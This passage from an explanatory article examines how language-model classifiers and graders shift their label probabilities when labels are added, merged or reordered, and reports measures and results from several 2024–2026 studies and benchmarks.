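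Repeating each request shows the run-to-run noise, though some models have none. Feng sent identical requests three times to 22 decision models on his own machines, and each model returned the same probabilities every time. Two of five hosted models varied slightly. Jev usually gives different probabilities for two identical requests, so Rajput and colleagues sent at least two requests with each list they compared. Repeats make the measurement of each item more precise but provide no information about other items, so the margin of error has to come from the variation between items.

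The last precaution is to write down the hypotheses before measuring anything. Rajput and colleagues compared five kinds of added label on two main data sets, which makes ten comparisons, and chance can make one of ten look significant. They corrected for this, and fixed the items, the added labels, the analysis code and the rule for each verdict in advance. Predicting the direction of the shift also matters, because a researcher who hasn't chosen one beforehand can explain either result. When the added label resembles the wrong answer, a shift toward the right answer fits the similarity effect, and a shift away from the right answer fits the attraction effect.

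Predictions made this way often fail. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) reports ten such predictions about Laya, a small open decision model, of which two held. One was that longer label lists would lower the log-odds of the right label against a rival label in the released version of Laya, but the log-odds rose.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the shift in the log-odds of the two outer labels:

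ΔL = L(long list) − L(short list).

For example, a grader might assign an answer probabilities of 0.60 for "correct" and 0.40 for "incorrect" on the short list. On the long list, it might assign 0.50 for "correct", 0.25 for "incorrect" and 0.25 for "partly correct". L would then rise from 0.405 to 0.693, a shift of 0.29 nats toward "correct".

The logarithm is infinite when one of the two probabilities is 0. Jev rounds its probabilities to hundredths, and in a pilot a third of them were exactly 0. Rajput and colleagues therefore add a small constant to both:

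L = ln( (P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005) ).

In the example, this changes the shift only from 0.29 to 0.28, but it matters more at the extremes. If A rises from 0.99 to 1.00 and B falls from 0.01 to 0.00, L increases by 1.1 nats, although the change may be only rounding. Rajput and colleagues measure shifts only on contested items, where both labels received at least 0.05. These were about a quarter of all items, so their figures describe borderline texts, not typical ones.

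The average of the signed shifts shows whether a new label tends to favor one side. It can be zero even if every answer shifts, for instance when a middle label makes good answers look better and bad answers look worse. Averaging the absolute shifts avoids that problem but counts noise as an effect, because absolute values can't cancel. If each measurement of L has bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a grader with no menu dependence will show an average absolute shift of 0.11 nats.

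Subtracting the average absolute difference between repeats corrects the average absolute shift for noise when both lists are equally noisy, but it can overstate menu dependence when they are not. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 on the short list and 0.3 on the long one, a grader with no menu dependence has an average absolute shift of 0.252 and an average repeat difference of 0.226. The remaining 0.026 looks like a menu effect. Rajput and colleagues found this upward bias in simulated data that contained no effect.

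Squares are easier to correct, because the variances of independent errors simply add up. The second measure is the squared excess:

y = ΔL² − (n_c² + n_2²) / 2,

where n_c is the difference between two repeats with the long list and n_2 the difference between two repeats with the short one. Call the true shift δ and the two noise variances σ_c² and σ_2². On average, ΔL² is δ² + σ_c² + σ_2². A difference between two repeats contains the noise twice, so n_c² averages 2σ_c² and n_2² averages 2σ_2². Half their sum is σ_c² + σ_2², and subtracting it leaves δ².

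An answer with a shift of 0.30 and repeat differences of 0.20 and 0.10 has y = 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065. Another answer with the same repeat differences and a shift of 0.05 has y = 0.0025 − 0.025 = −0.0225. The negative value means that this answer moved less than expected from its noise. The two values average 0.021, and the square root, 0.15 nats, estimates the typical size of the true shift. Setting negative values to zero before averaging would bring back the upward bias. The method fails if the service returns a stored response to a repeated request, because the repeats then agree perfectly and all the noise counts as menu dependence.

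Feng works with probabilities instead of log-odds. His measure removes the new label, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and takes the total variation distance from the short-list probabilities:

TV = ½ × (sum of |P_long(a) − P_short(a)| over the shared labels a).

In the example, 0.50 and 0.25 become 0.667 and 0.333 after rescaling. These differ from 0.60 and 0.40 by 0.067 each, so the distance is 0.067. The grader fails the test because this exceeds Feng's tolerance of 0.05.

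If an answer started at 0.95 for "correct" and 0.05 for "incorrect", the same shift of 0.29 nats would move "correct" only to 0.962. The total variation distance would be 0.012, and the grader would pass. Total variation therefore suits an operator who cares about thresholds near the middle of the range, while log-odds also detect changes when the grader is nearly sure. Rescaling becomes unreliable when the middle label takes almost all the probability. If it leaves 0.02 for "correct" and 0.01 for "incorrect", a rounding change of 0.01 can move the rescaled probability of "correct" from 0.67 to 0.50.

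A tolerance of 0.05 is a convention. When Feng recalculated his benchmark with other values, the ranking of the models barely changed between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.2, most violations were within the tolerance and the ranking was quite different. The measure also doesn't subtract noise. This did little harm in Feng's tests, but a grader that samples its verdicts could fail because of noise even if it has no menu dependence.

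The fourth measure needs only the verdicts. It is the share of answers that cross from one outer label to the other when the list changes, less the share that do so between two identical requests with the short list:

excess crossovers = crossover rate − flip rate.

If the grader with 8 crossovers in 100 answers also changed 3 of 100 answers between identical runs, its crossover rate would exceed its run-to-run change rate by 5 percentage points. Rajput and colleagues report similar rates for Jev, but they count every change of the top label, including moves to the new label, which aren't crossovers.

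Subtracting the whole flip rate is too strict for a grader that samples its verdicts. If the grader picks "correct" with probability p and "incorrect" otherwise, two identical requests disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If adding "partly correct" takes a share m of the verdicts and IIA holds, the probability of a crossover is 2p(1 − p)(1 − m), because an answer that moves to "partly correct" can't also cross. With p = 0.6 and m = 0.2, the flip rate is 48 percent and the crossover rate is 38 percent. A grader with no menu dependence would therefore have an excess of −10 percentage points, and the subtraction could hide a real effect of about that size.

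The direction of the crossovers provides evidence because, under IIA, a move from "correct" to "incorrect" is exactly as likely as the reverse. All 8 of that grader's crossovers went the same way, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 128. Huber and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared their students' changes of mind in each direction.

### Adding a clone

Rajput and colleagues test which rule a model follows instead of IIA, which none of these measures shows. They add a clone, B′, which paraphrases the wrong label B, and calculate two shifts from the same responses. The pair shift compares A with B alone, while the pooled shift compares A with B and B′ together.

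| | Pair shift | Pooled shift |
|---|---|---|
| Luce | 0 | −ln 2 = −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0 |

They decided in advance what would count as a match. To match Luce, the 90 percent confidence interval of the pair shift had to lie within 0.10 of zero, and the 95 percent interval of the pooled shift had to include −0.69. Elimination by aspects had the mirror-image rule. Any other result counted as intermediate, and Jev fell into this category.

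A result between the two predictions can look quite different on the two measures. For example, a grader gives 0.60 to "correct" and 0.40 to "incorrect". After the operator adds "wrong", it gives 0.58 to "correct", 0.28 to "incorrect" and 0.14 to "wrong". The pair shift is 0.32, a little under half of what elimination by aspects predicts. The pooled shift is −0.08, almost 90 percent of the way from Luce's prediction to that of elimination by aspects.

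The pair shift reaches ln 2 (about 0.69) only if the model picks the copy as often as the original. If "correct" keeps its 0.60, and "incorrect" and "wrong" get 0.27 and 0.13, the pair shift is 0.39. It is above zero even though "correct" has lost nothing, so the pooled shift is the better measure for an operator who wants to know whether adding a synonym makes good answers fail.

The paraphrase also has to be closer in meaning to the wrong label B than to the right label A. Rajput and colleagues checked this with an embedding model, which turns a phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They left out the 69 paraphrases, out of 2,500, that were closer to A.

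### Nested lists

To see how an effect grows with the length of the list, Khan and colleagues use nested lists, in which every longer list contains all the shorter ones. For each item, they shuffle the wrong labels once and add them to the right label in that order. They then compare the right label with the first wrong label, which is on every list, as the others are added one at a time. If they drew fresh labels for each length instead, any difference between a list of four and a list of eight would depend partly on which labels were on each. Rajput and colleagues also nest their lists, up to 255 options.

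A grader's list could grow in the same way, from two labels to three by adding "partly correct", then to five by adding "mostly correct" and "mostly incorrect". The same requests can test regularity, which requires that adding labels never raises the probability of an existing one. Rajput and colleagues leave that test to future work.

Khan and colleagues had to correct for Laya's temperature, the number by which it divides its scores before the softmax. In the released version, the temperature depends on the length of the list. It is 1.91 for two options, 1.76 for three to five, and 1.00 for six to ten. The log-odds of two options are the gap between their scores divided by the temperature, so a constant gap of 2 gives log-odds of 1.05 on a list of two, 1.14 on a list of three and 2.00 on a list of six.

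Khan and colleagues multiply the log-odds between two labels by the temperature to recover the gap between their logits, then compare that gap across label lists. A customer who sees only the probabilities gets the distortion whatever its source, but the conversion shows how much comes from the network and how much from the temperature setting, which the developer could change.

They also ran the test in the other direction, from pairs to the full list. They asked Laya to choose between the right label and each wrong label in turn. Under IIA, those pairs determine the probability of the right label A on the full list:

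P(A) = 1 / (1 + sum of the odds of b against A over all wrong labels b).

A grader with no menu dependence that favors "correct" over "partly correct" by 3 to 1, and over "incorrect" by 2 to 1, should pick "correct" from all three with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 0.55. On Laya's full lists of 12 and 24 options, the accuracy predicted from pairs was within 5 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but the predicted probabilities of the right label were off by 9 to 23 points on average. A test that compared only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the menu dependence.

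### A ranking test from 2024

Zhao and colleagues used a method that needs no probabilities. They asked Llama-3-70B, two Qwen-1.5 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to rank the four options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They then removed one option and asked for a ranking of the other three. Under the ordering version of IIA, it should match the first ranking with the missing option crossed out. Their similarity score is

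Sim = 1 − MED / 2n,

where MED, the minimum edit distance, is the smallest number of edits that turns one ranking into the other, and n is the number of options. Turning B, C, D into C, B, D takes one deletion and one insertion, so with n = 3 the similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

The models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when Zhao and colleagues removed a wrong option, but only between 0.50 and 0.66 when they removed the right answer. The researchers conclude that irrelevant alternatives easily sway the models' preferences.

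The numbers are hard to interpret because no chance level was reported for this test. If the edits are insertions and deletions and n is 3, two unrelated rankings have an average similarity of 0.67. All five models scored below that when the right answer was missing. Their rankings are unlikely to have been less similar than unrelated ones, so the edit distance may have picked up something besides the order, such as option letters that changed when the list got shorter. Counting reversed pairs would be clearer, since unrelated rankings reverse half of the pairs on average.

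The test has other weaknesses. The right answer is hardly an irrelevant alternative, and a model has little reason to rank three wrong answers consistently. Zhao and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that each model would always write its most probable token, but they did not report repeating any requests. Hosted models can vary slightly even at that setting, so some of the changes may be run-to-run noise.

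### Merging and dropping labels

The second set of requests is necessary because an operator can't derive two-label verdicts from three-label ones. Merging "partly correct" into one of the outer labels, or dropping the verdicts that use it, does not give the result of asking again with two labels.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of merging. It tested six language models as graders of an AI agent's plans for which software tools to use and in what order. The graders gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, and a program given the correct plan supplied a reference score between 0 and 1. A grader's alignment is 100 percent when its scores always equal the reference, and falls as the average gap between them grows.

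To simulate a two-level scale, Verma and colleagues replaced every score of 0.5 with 0 if the reference was below 0.5 and with 1 otherwise.

| Grader | Alignment, three levels | Alignment, two levels | Share of 0.5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
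| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

The two rankings are almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 means the same order. Verma and colleagues conclude that the 0.5 verdicts carry information that a two-level scale loses, and recommend keeping three levels.

Much of the reshuffling comes from the remapping rule, which changes each 0.5 to match the reference. Every 0.5 therefore counts as correct, and the two graders that used it most often move to the top of the ranking. A grader that answered 0.5 every time would score 100 percent. With only six graders, the correlation is also very uncertain. Nobody asked the graders again with only two levels, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have ranked if forced to choose.

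A fairer merge would use a rule that ignores the reference, such as counting every 0.5 as a fail. Even then, the merged verdicts match those from a new run with the merged labels only if the partition law holds for the grader, and for many models it doesn't. When Feng merged two options and asked again, the merged option's probability was within 0.05 of the sum of the two original probabilities in 59 percent of tests, and in 61 percent when the options were neighboring levels of a scale.

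Dropping items that receive a middle verdict changes which items the operator compares. Suppose a grader without a "partly correct" label agrees with a human examiner on 80 of 100 answers. When the label is added, the grader moves 20 answers to it, including 10 on which it had agreed with the examiner, and leaves its other verdicts unchanged. If the operator drops those 20 answers, agreement rises to 70 of 80, or 87.5 percent, even though the grader already agreed with the examiner on the same 70 answers before the label was added.

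The change can be much larger for agreement between graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same score in 70 percent of the cases that Verma and colleagues compared, and in nearly all their disagreements, one of them gave a 0.5. Removing every case with a 0.5 leaves 62 percent, and the graders agree on more than 98 percent of those.

Discarding "partly correct" is safe in the check of Luce's axiom from the first section because the operator rescales each answer's probabilities separately and every answer stays in the comparison. If the operator has only one verdict per answer, they should compare the two lists on the same answers. They should use a separate run with the long list to choose which answers to keep, so that chance variation in a verdict doesn't affect both the selection and the result.

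## What happens to a text classifier's odds when its label list grows?

Three studies from late 2026 measured menu dependence in text classifiers. Most of the labels they added were unrelated to the text, similar to a label already on the list, or copies of one. Almost none were middle labels like "partly correct", so the studies can't show how a grader treats half-right answers. But they do include the cases where a shift in the odds between the original labels is hardest to justify. For example, adding the label "sports" gives a bank's classifier no new information about which of two reasons a customer had for writing.

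Rajput and colleagues ran the largest study, sending Jev 299,463 requests at a cost of about seven dollars. They used 1,000 bank customer messages from the data set BANKING77, which has 77 labels for what the customer wants, and 1,000 queries from CLINC150, which has 150 such labels. As a control, they used 500 news articles from AG News, which has four topics.

### One added label

For each text, Jev first chose between the right label and the strongest wrong label. Rajput and colleagues then added a third label: an unrelated one (such as a news topic for a message to a bank), a random one from the same set, the one most similar to the right label, the one most similar to the wrong label, or a paraphrase of the wrong label.

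| Added label | Typical shift, BANKING77 | Typical shift, CLINC150 | Typical shift, AG News | Average shift toward the right label | Probability it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
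| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

All shifts are in nats. The average shifts combine BANKING77 and CLINC150, with the added label last on the list. The last column is for BANKING77. The typical shift is the square root of the average squared excess, so it excludes run-to-run noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats on the two main data sets. On both data sets, all five kinds of label moved the odds by more than chance would explain.

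Adding a similar label shifts the log odds by about 0.3 nats, which lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or raises it to 0.76. A bank that automatically answers messages when the probability is at least 0.65 would send some of them to a human only because it had added a label.

The unrelated label received about a thousandth of the probability, yet the log-odds between the other two labels typically moved by 0.20 to 0.23 nats on the main data sets. If the correct label started at 0.60 and the rival at 0.40, a shift of 0.2 nats would raise the correct label to about 0.65 or the rival to about 0.45, depending on its direction. Either increase would violate regularity. Rajput and colleagues didn't test regularity, but these figures imply that Jev violates it on at least some texts.

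On BANKING77 as a whole, Jev's top label changed for 5 to 6 percent of texts when the added label was unrelated, random or similar, and for 15 percent when it was a paraphrase. Identical requests with the short list gave different top labels about 1 percent of the time. That figure and the others aren't quite comparable, because Rajput and colleagues tested the longer list in two orderings and counted a change in either one, which gave the top label more chances to differ.

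To come first out of three, a label needs at least a third of the probability. The unrelated and random labels averaged 0.1 percent of the probability, so they can almost never have come first, and nearly all the changes they caused must have been switches between the right label and its rival. The 15 percent for the paraphrase is less worrying than it looks, because many of those changes are probably switches from the rival to its paraphrase, which only reword a wrong answer.

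Crossovers in the two directions largely canceled out, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed them. Jev picked the right label for 85.5 percent of all texts when the list had two labels, and for 85.3 to 86.1 percent when it had three.

The shifts in nats were estimated only on the contested texts, 647 of the 2,500. On the contested texts in BANKING77, most added labels changed the top label 14 to 16 percent of the time, and the paraphrase changed it 31 percent of the time. Nobody has estimated the shift for the other three-quarters of the texts. If it were also 0.3 nats, it would change a probability of 0.97 only to 0.96 or 0.98, which would rarely matter to a customer.

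### Which way the odds move

Adding a label similar to the rival shifted the odds toward the right label by 0.10 nats on average. This fits Tversky's similarity effect and rules out an attraction effect, which would have shifted the odds toward the rival. The similarity effect also predicts that adding a label similar to the right one will lower the right label's odds against the rival, but Rajput and colleagues found no such drop. The average shift was +0.01 nats, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to +0.04.

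One possible reason is a general drift toward the right label. Adding unrelated or random labels moved the odds slightly in that direction, apparently only where Jev already favored the right label. If similar labels also cause a drift of about 0.04 nats, similarity itself would shift the odds by about 0.06 nats when the new label resembles the rival and 0.03 when it resembles the right label. These amounts are small, and Rajput and colleagues treat the drift as exploratory.

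The new label's position also mattered. When it was at the top of the list instead of the bottom, a label similar to the rival shifted the odds toward the right label by 0.18 nats, a label similar to the right one by 0.10, and the paraphrase by 0.57. The average effect of unrelated and random labels stayed close to zero in every position. In a check on 200 texts, replacing the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the original wording into a description didn't reduce the shifts.

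Jev's answers can also change when only the order of the list changes. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked two versions of Jev 1,700 exam questions with 4 to 32 options each, in the original order and seven others. Version 1.13, which Rajput and colleagues tested, got 855 questions right in the original order but got 231 of those wrong in at least one other order. Substantially fewer correct answers became wrong when the original order was repeated. Song and colleagues also compared short and long lists, but the questions differed too, so the comparison doesn't show what adding an option does.

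### A paraphrase of the wrong label

Adding a paraphrase of the rival label raised the log-odds of the right label against the original rival by 0.365 nats. This is about halfway between the predictions of Luce's rule (no change) and elimination by aspects (a rise of 0.69). The log-odds of the right label against the rival and its paraphrase combined fell by 0.110 nats, which is much closer to the prediction of elimination by aspects (no change) than to that of Luce's rule (a fall of 0.69).

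Adding a paraphrase of a wrong label to the list lowered the right label's average probability only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640. Under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 0.49. If a grader behaved the same way, adding "wrong" to a list that already had "incorrect" would make few correct answers fail.

The paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wording. The two labels together averaged 0.360, and the paraphrase got 0.124 of that, about a third. In a quarter of the texts, though, Jev gave the paraphrase more than the original. The original's average fell from 0.344 to 0.236, so a threshold on that label would catch fewer cases after the operator added a synonym, even though neither the texts nor the label's meaning had changed.

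Language models drafted the paraphrases and checked a sample of 300 similar labels, finding four that could have been right answers. Rajput and colleagues estimate that about 15 more such labels remain among the contested texts and slightly inflate the shifts for similar labels.

### Up to 255 labels

Rajput and colleagues then lengthened the label lists for 1,000 texts from the two main data sets. They kept the right label and its rival in the first two places and added labels that were either unrelated or from the same data set. When a data set's own labels ran out, they filled the remaining places with unrelated ones.

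| Labels on the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, same data set | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

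The shift is measured relative to the two-label list, using the 283 contested texts among the 1,000. It grew with every doubling of the list. A shift of 1 nat lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raises it to 0.86, so a threshold chosen in a trial with a few labels may work badly with the full list. Checking accuracy does not reveal this problem, since Jev was as accurate with 64 labels from the same data set as with two, although the typical shift was 0.60 nats.

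Unrelated labels hurt the right label's odds more than related ones did, although they should be easier to rule out. On lists of 16 or more labels, unrelated labels lowered the right label's odds over its rival on average. With 255 labels, the average shift was −0.31 nats, which cuts those odds by about a quarter. The 253 unrelated labels together received only 6.8 percent of the probability.

The order of the labels also matters more in longer lists, at least in models that work like Jev. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used open language models as decision models by reading the probability of each option's letter, then shuffled the options. Shuffling changed the answers to a larger share of questions when there were more options, because the models were less certain and order influences uncertain answers more.

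### Separate questions

A customer can send Jev several questions about one text in a single request. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev to choose between the right label and its rival. They sent this question alone, then with up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions or with a question about one of the two labels. The average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.0006 in every condition. A label therefore affects the odds only when it is on the same question's list.

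Most open decision models keep questions separate too. Feng found that 19 of 21 passed every test of this kind. One of the two exceptions reads all the questions in a request as a single sequence, and the other includes every question in the prompt when answering each question. When Feng reversed the order of the questions, these two models kept their probabilities within 0.05 in only 13 and 4 percent of tests.

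Because questions in one request don't affect each other in Jev, an operator could avoid using a list by asking a separate yes/no question about each label and picking the label with the highest probability of "yes". Rajput and colleagues tried this with up to 128 labels. The log of the ratio between two labels' "yes" probabilities typically changed by no more than 0.02 nats, whichever other labels they added. Duplicate labels do no harm either, because the "yes" probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

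But asking separate questions gave the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than asking a single question with the same labels. With 128 labels, the separate questions were right for 69.3 percent of texts, against 84.9 percent for the single question. Even if every tie for first place counted as correct, the separate questions would reach only 78.5 percent overall, against 85.4 percent for the single question.

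In Feng's tests, the probability a model gave an option when asked "Is it this option?" was within 0.05 of the probability it gave that option in a list only 8 percent of the time. An operator who switched from a list to separate questions would therefore have to choose new thresholds.

### Two models for comparison

Rajput and colleagues ran the same experiments on two open models that treat the label list in opposite ways. Kev-4B scores each label independently, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. The other, a prompt readout from the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base, puts the whole list in the prompt and reads off the probability of each label's name.

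| | Jev | Kev-4B | Prompt readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added label, main data sets (nats) | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Right label against rival and paraphrase together (nats) | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy, 2 labels | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, 255 labels, mostly unrelated | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy, 255 labels, data set's own first | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

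Kev-4B comes close to satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it has the weakness that Debreu pointed out. Adding a paraphrase of the rival label takes 0.56 nats off the log-odds of the right label against the rival and its paraphrase combined, enough to lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.46. Kev-4B also loses accuracy fastest as the list grows, because every added label gets a share of the probability. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) describes a related drawback, that a model scoring options one at a time can't compare them directly. Kev-4B's steadier odds therefore don't make it the better classifier for a long list.

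All the accuracy figures in the table are for contested texts, which puts Jev at a disadvantage. Rajput and colleagues chose those texts because Jev was unsure about them, and some of them may have been easy for the other two models.

The prompt readout is the least stable of the three, and with two labels it is barely better than chance. It resembles a language model used as a grader, since both get the label list in a prompt, but it comes from a small base model that was not trained to follow instructions. None of the three studies ran these tests on a current general-purpose chat model, so 1 nat is not a reasonable estimate of the shift in such a model.

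### The open model Laya

Khan and colleagues repeated the test on Laya, whose internal scores can be inspected. They compared the released version with one they had fine-tuned on 2,818 examples, 1,145 of which came from a 12-topic question about support tickets. They tested both versions on that question, on a question with 12 departments for personnel requests, and on all 24 labels together. The fine-tuning examples included none from the personnel question.

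The lists were nested, and the shifts compare the right label with one randomly chosen wrong label.

| Question | Version | Shift per doubling of the list (nats) | Accuracy, full list | Accuracy predicted from pairs | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, 12 labels | Released | +0.24 | 73.9% | 74.8% | 84% |
| Support tickets, 12 labels | Fine-tuned | +0.80 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 94% |
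| Personnel, 12 labels | Released | +0.28 | 83.4% | 80.6% | 87% |
| Personnel, 12 labels | Fine-tuned | +2.07 | 86.0% | 82.8% | 91% |
| Combined, 24 labels | Released | +0.54 | 67.6% | 65.4% | 78% |
| Combined, 24 labels | Fine-tuned | +1.75 | 79.7% | 75.0% | 86% |

IIA fails in all six rows. The shifts describe Laya's internal scores before it divides them by a temperature. The fine-tuned version always divides by 5, so the log-odds computed from the probabilities a customer sees rise by 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling, rather than 0.80 to 2.07. These log-odds still clearly depend on the label list, but the shifts are closer in size to Jev's.

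The released version divides its internal scores by a smaller number when the label list is longer, which makes the change in its probabilities larger. On the personnel question, the average gap between the two internal scores grew from 3.6 with two labels to 4.3 with ten. The divisor fell from 1.91 to 1.00, so the log-odds in the output rose from 1.9 to 4.3. If the divisor had stayed at 1.91, the log-odds would have reached only 2.3. Most of the change a customer would notice on this question therefore comes from the divisor, which the developer chose.

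All six shifts favored the right label, while long lists of unrelated labels moved Jev's odds against it. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Rajput and colleagues tracked the strongest rival label, while Khan and colleagues tracked a random one and did not control how similar the added labels were to that rival. The texts also differ, since a language model wrote and labeled all the test texts for Laya.

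### Why pairs still predict accuracy

Khan and colleagues predicted accuracy from pairwise comparisons, counting the choice from a list as correct if the right label beat every wrong label. Their predictions were close to the measured accuracy in every row of the table, even though independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails in all of them.

Accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, and the right label usually leads by a wide margin. With two labels, the released version's average lead on the personnel question was 3.6 on the internal scale. A shift of half a nat rarely reverses a lead that large, and the shifts mostly increased the lead.

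Another reason is that most errors come from one strong rival rather than many weak ones. Given one list that Laya got wrong and one that it got right, the strength of the strongest rival in the pairs identified the list it got wrong 83 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 84 percent for the number of rivals that beat the right label. A rival strong enough to win on the full list usually wins its pair too.

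The remaining disagreements largely cancel out. For the released version on support tickets, the two accuracies differ by less than 1 point, but the outcomes differ for 16 percent of lists. In about half of these, the right label won every pair but lost on the full list, and in the rest it lost at least one pair but won on the full list.

In 22 to 38 percent of its errors on the longest lists, Laya chose a wrong label from the full list even though it chose the right label over each of the others when offered only two. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that a label chosen from a list also be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. Run-to-run noise is an unlikely cause, because Laya showed none in Feng's tests.

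However, label order could explain many of these cases. On support tickets, the released version's answer changed for 12 percent of texts between two random orders of the same 12 labels. That is not far below the 16 percent of lists with different outcomes. The other rows show a similar pattern.

Khan and colleagues also found a simple formula for how accuracy falls as the number of labels K grows:

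ln( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ) = a − c × ln(K − 1).

If IIA held and all wrong labels were equally strong rivals, c would be 1. The measured values were between 0.68 and 0.88, so accuracy fell more slowly than it would with c at 1. For a model that is right 96 percent of the time with two labels, the formula gives an accuracy of 69 percent with 12 labels if c is 1, and 80 percent if c is 0.75. A value below 1 doesn't prove menu dependence, because most of the added labels may just be weak rivals.

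Khan and colleagues fitted the formula to lists of up to six labels. It then predicted accuracy to within 0.6 points on average for lists of 7 to 12 labels, and to within 1.2 points for lists of 16 to 24. It failed on a mixed collection of 35 labels, where its predictions for lists longer than 12 were off by 5 to 11 points. An operator can therefore often predict how many more mistakes a longer list will cause, but can't predict what a probability of 0.80 will mean on that list.

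### Twenty-one open models

Feng's benchmark covers many more models in less detail. Its synthetic cases come from 12 fields, including customer support and grading schoolwork. It runs each model on 24 tests of each kind, with Feng's tolerance of 0.05.

| Change to the list | Average pass rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic option added | 87% | 25% | 100% |
| One option removed | 72% | 46% | 100% |
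| Two of the options offered alone | 67% | 4% | 100% |
| Exact copy of an option added | 67% | 0% | 96% |
| Two options merged | 59% | 0% | 96% |
| Neighboring levels of a scale merged | 61% | 17% | 92% |
| New level added beyond the top of a scale | 47% | 0% | 100% |

The first three rows test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Models pass less often when an option is removed than when an off-topic one is added, because the removed option is sometimes the right answer. The model then has to choose among wrong answers, and Feng compares its choice with those answers' original probabilities, which were close to zero, rescaled to sum to one. When he offers only two of the four options, the right answer is missing from half of the possible pairs, which may be why the pass rate is even lower.

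With only 24 tests per model, a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, but the largest differences are still clear. Three models passed every IIA test, while Verdict passed a third of them and the released version of Laya passed 46 percent. Kev-4B passed 87.5 percent, so its scores may not be completely independent of the label list, even though they were steady in the Jev study.

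The three perfect models differ greatly in accuracy. CLM, which scores each option independently, answered 63.5 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly, and Von answered 72.2 percent. Open-Jev-9B reached 88.4 percent, within a point of the most accurate model. A model can therefore keep its odds steady without losing as much accuracy as the Jev study might suggest, at least on lists of four options.

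Feng also scored a dummy model that ignores the text and gives every answer the same probability. It got 89.4 out of 100 over the whole benchmark, while the best real model got 83.9. Most of the laws require an answer to stay the same after some change, which is easy for a model that ignores the text. The dummy also gives a question and its opposite 0.50 each, which add up to 1 as required.

The dummy satisfies every law in four of the benchmark's five groups and 8 of the 17 laws in the fifth, so its average group score is 89.4. Its accuracy is 39.8 percent, the same as guessing. A developer could also raise a real model's score without improving the model, by increasing the temperature until its probabilities were nearly equal. The IIA pass rates therefore mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

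### Levels of a scale

The last two rows of the table are the closest to a grader's list because they concern ordered levels. If "good" is the top level and an operator adds "excellent" above it, only "good" should lose probability. Models passed this test less than half the time, and only two of the 21 always passed.

A pass rate doesn't show which levels gained probability. An operator would need to know whether the failures come from a preference for the middle of the scale, which would favor the lower levels and make grades harsher, or from a tendency to spread probability evenly over the levels, which would favor the top and make grades more generous.

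In the other test, Feng merged the four levels of a scale into two and asked the models again. An operator makes the opposite change when replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "correct", "more right than wrong", "more wrong than right" and "incorrect". In the 39 percent of tests that models failed, more than 0.05 of the probability moved from one half of the scale to the other between the two versions, although the four-level version only divided each half more finely.

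This failure is more serious than a change in the odds after adding a single "partly correct" label, because there may be good reason for that label to take more from one side than from the other. But none of the benchmark's tests adds a single level between two others, and the pass rates don't show how many verdicts crossed from one half to the other.

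## What happens when a grader may also answer "tie", "partly correct" or "conflicting"?

Most studies of graders with a middle label keep the list of labels fixed and report how often the grader used the middle one. That share can't show whether independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds, because IIA requires the odds between the outer labels to be the same with and without the middle label. Two of the six studies below compare lists with and without the label, but both also changed something else. All six still help answer the more basic question of whether graders use a middle label when they should and only then.

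### Adding "conflicting" to a fact-checker's list

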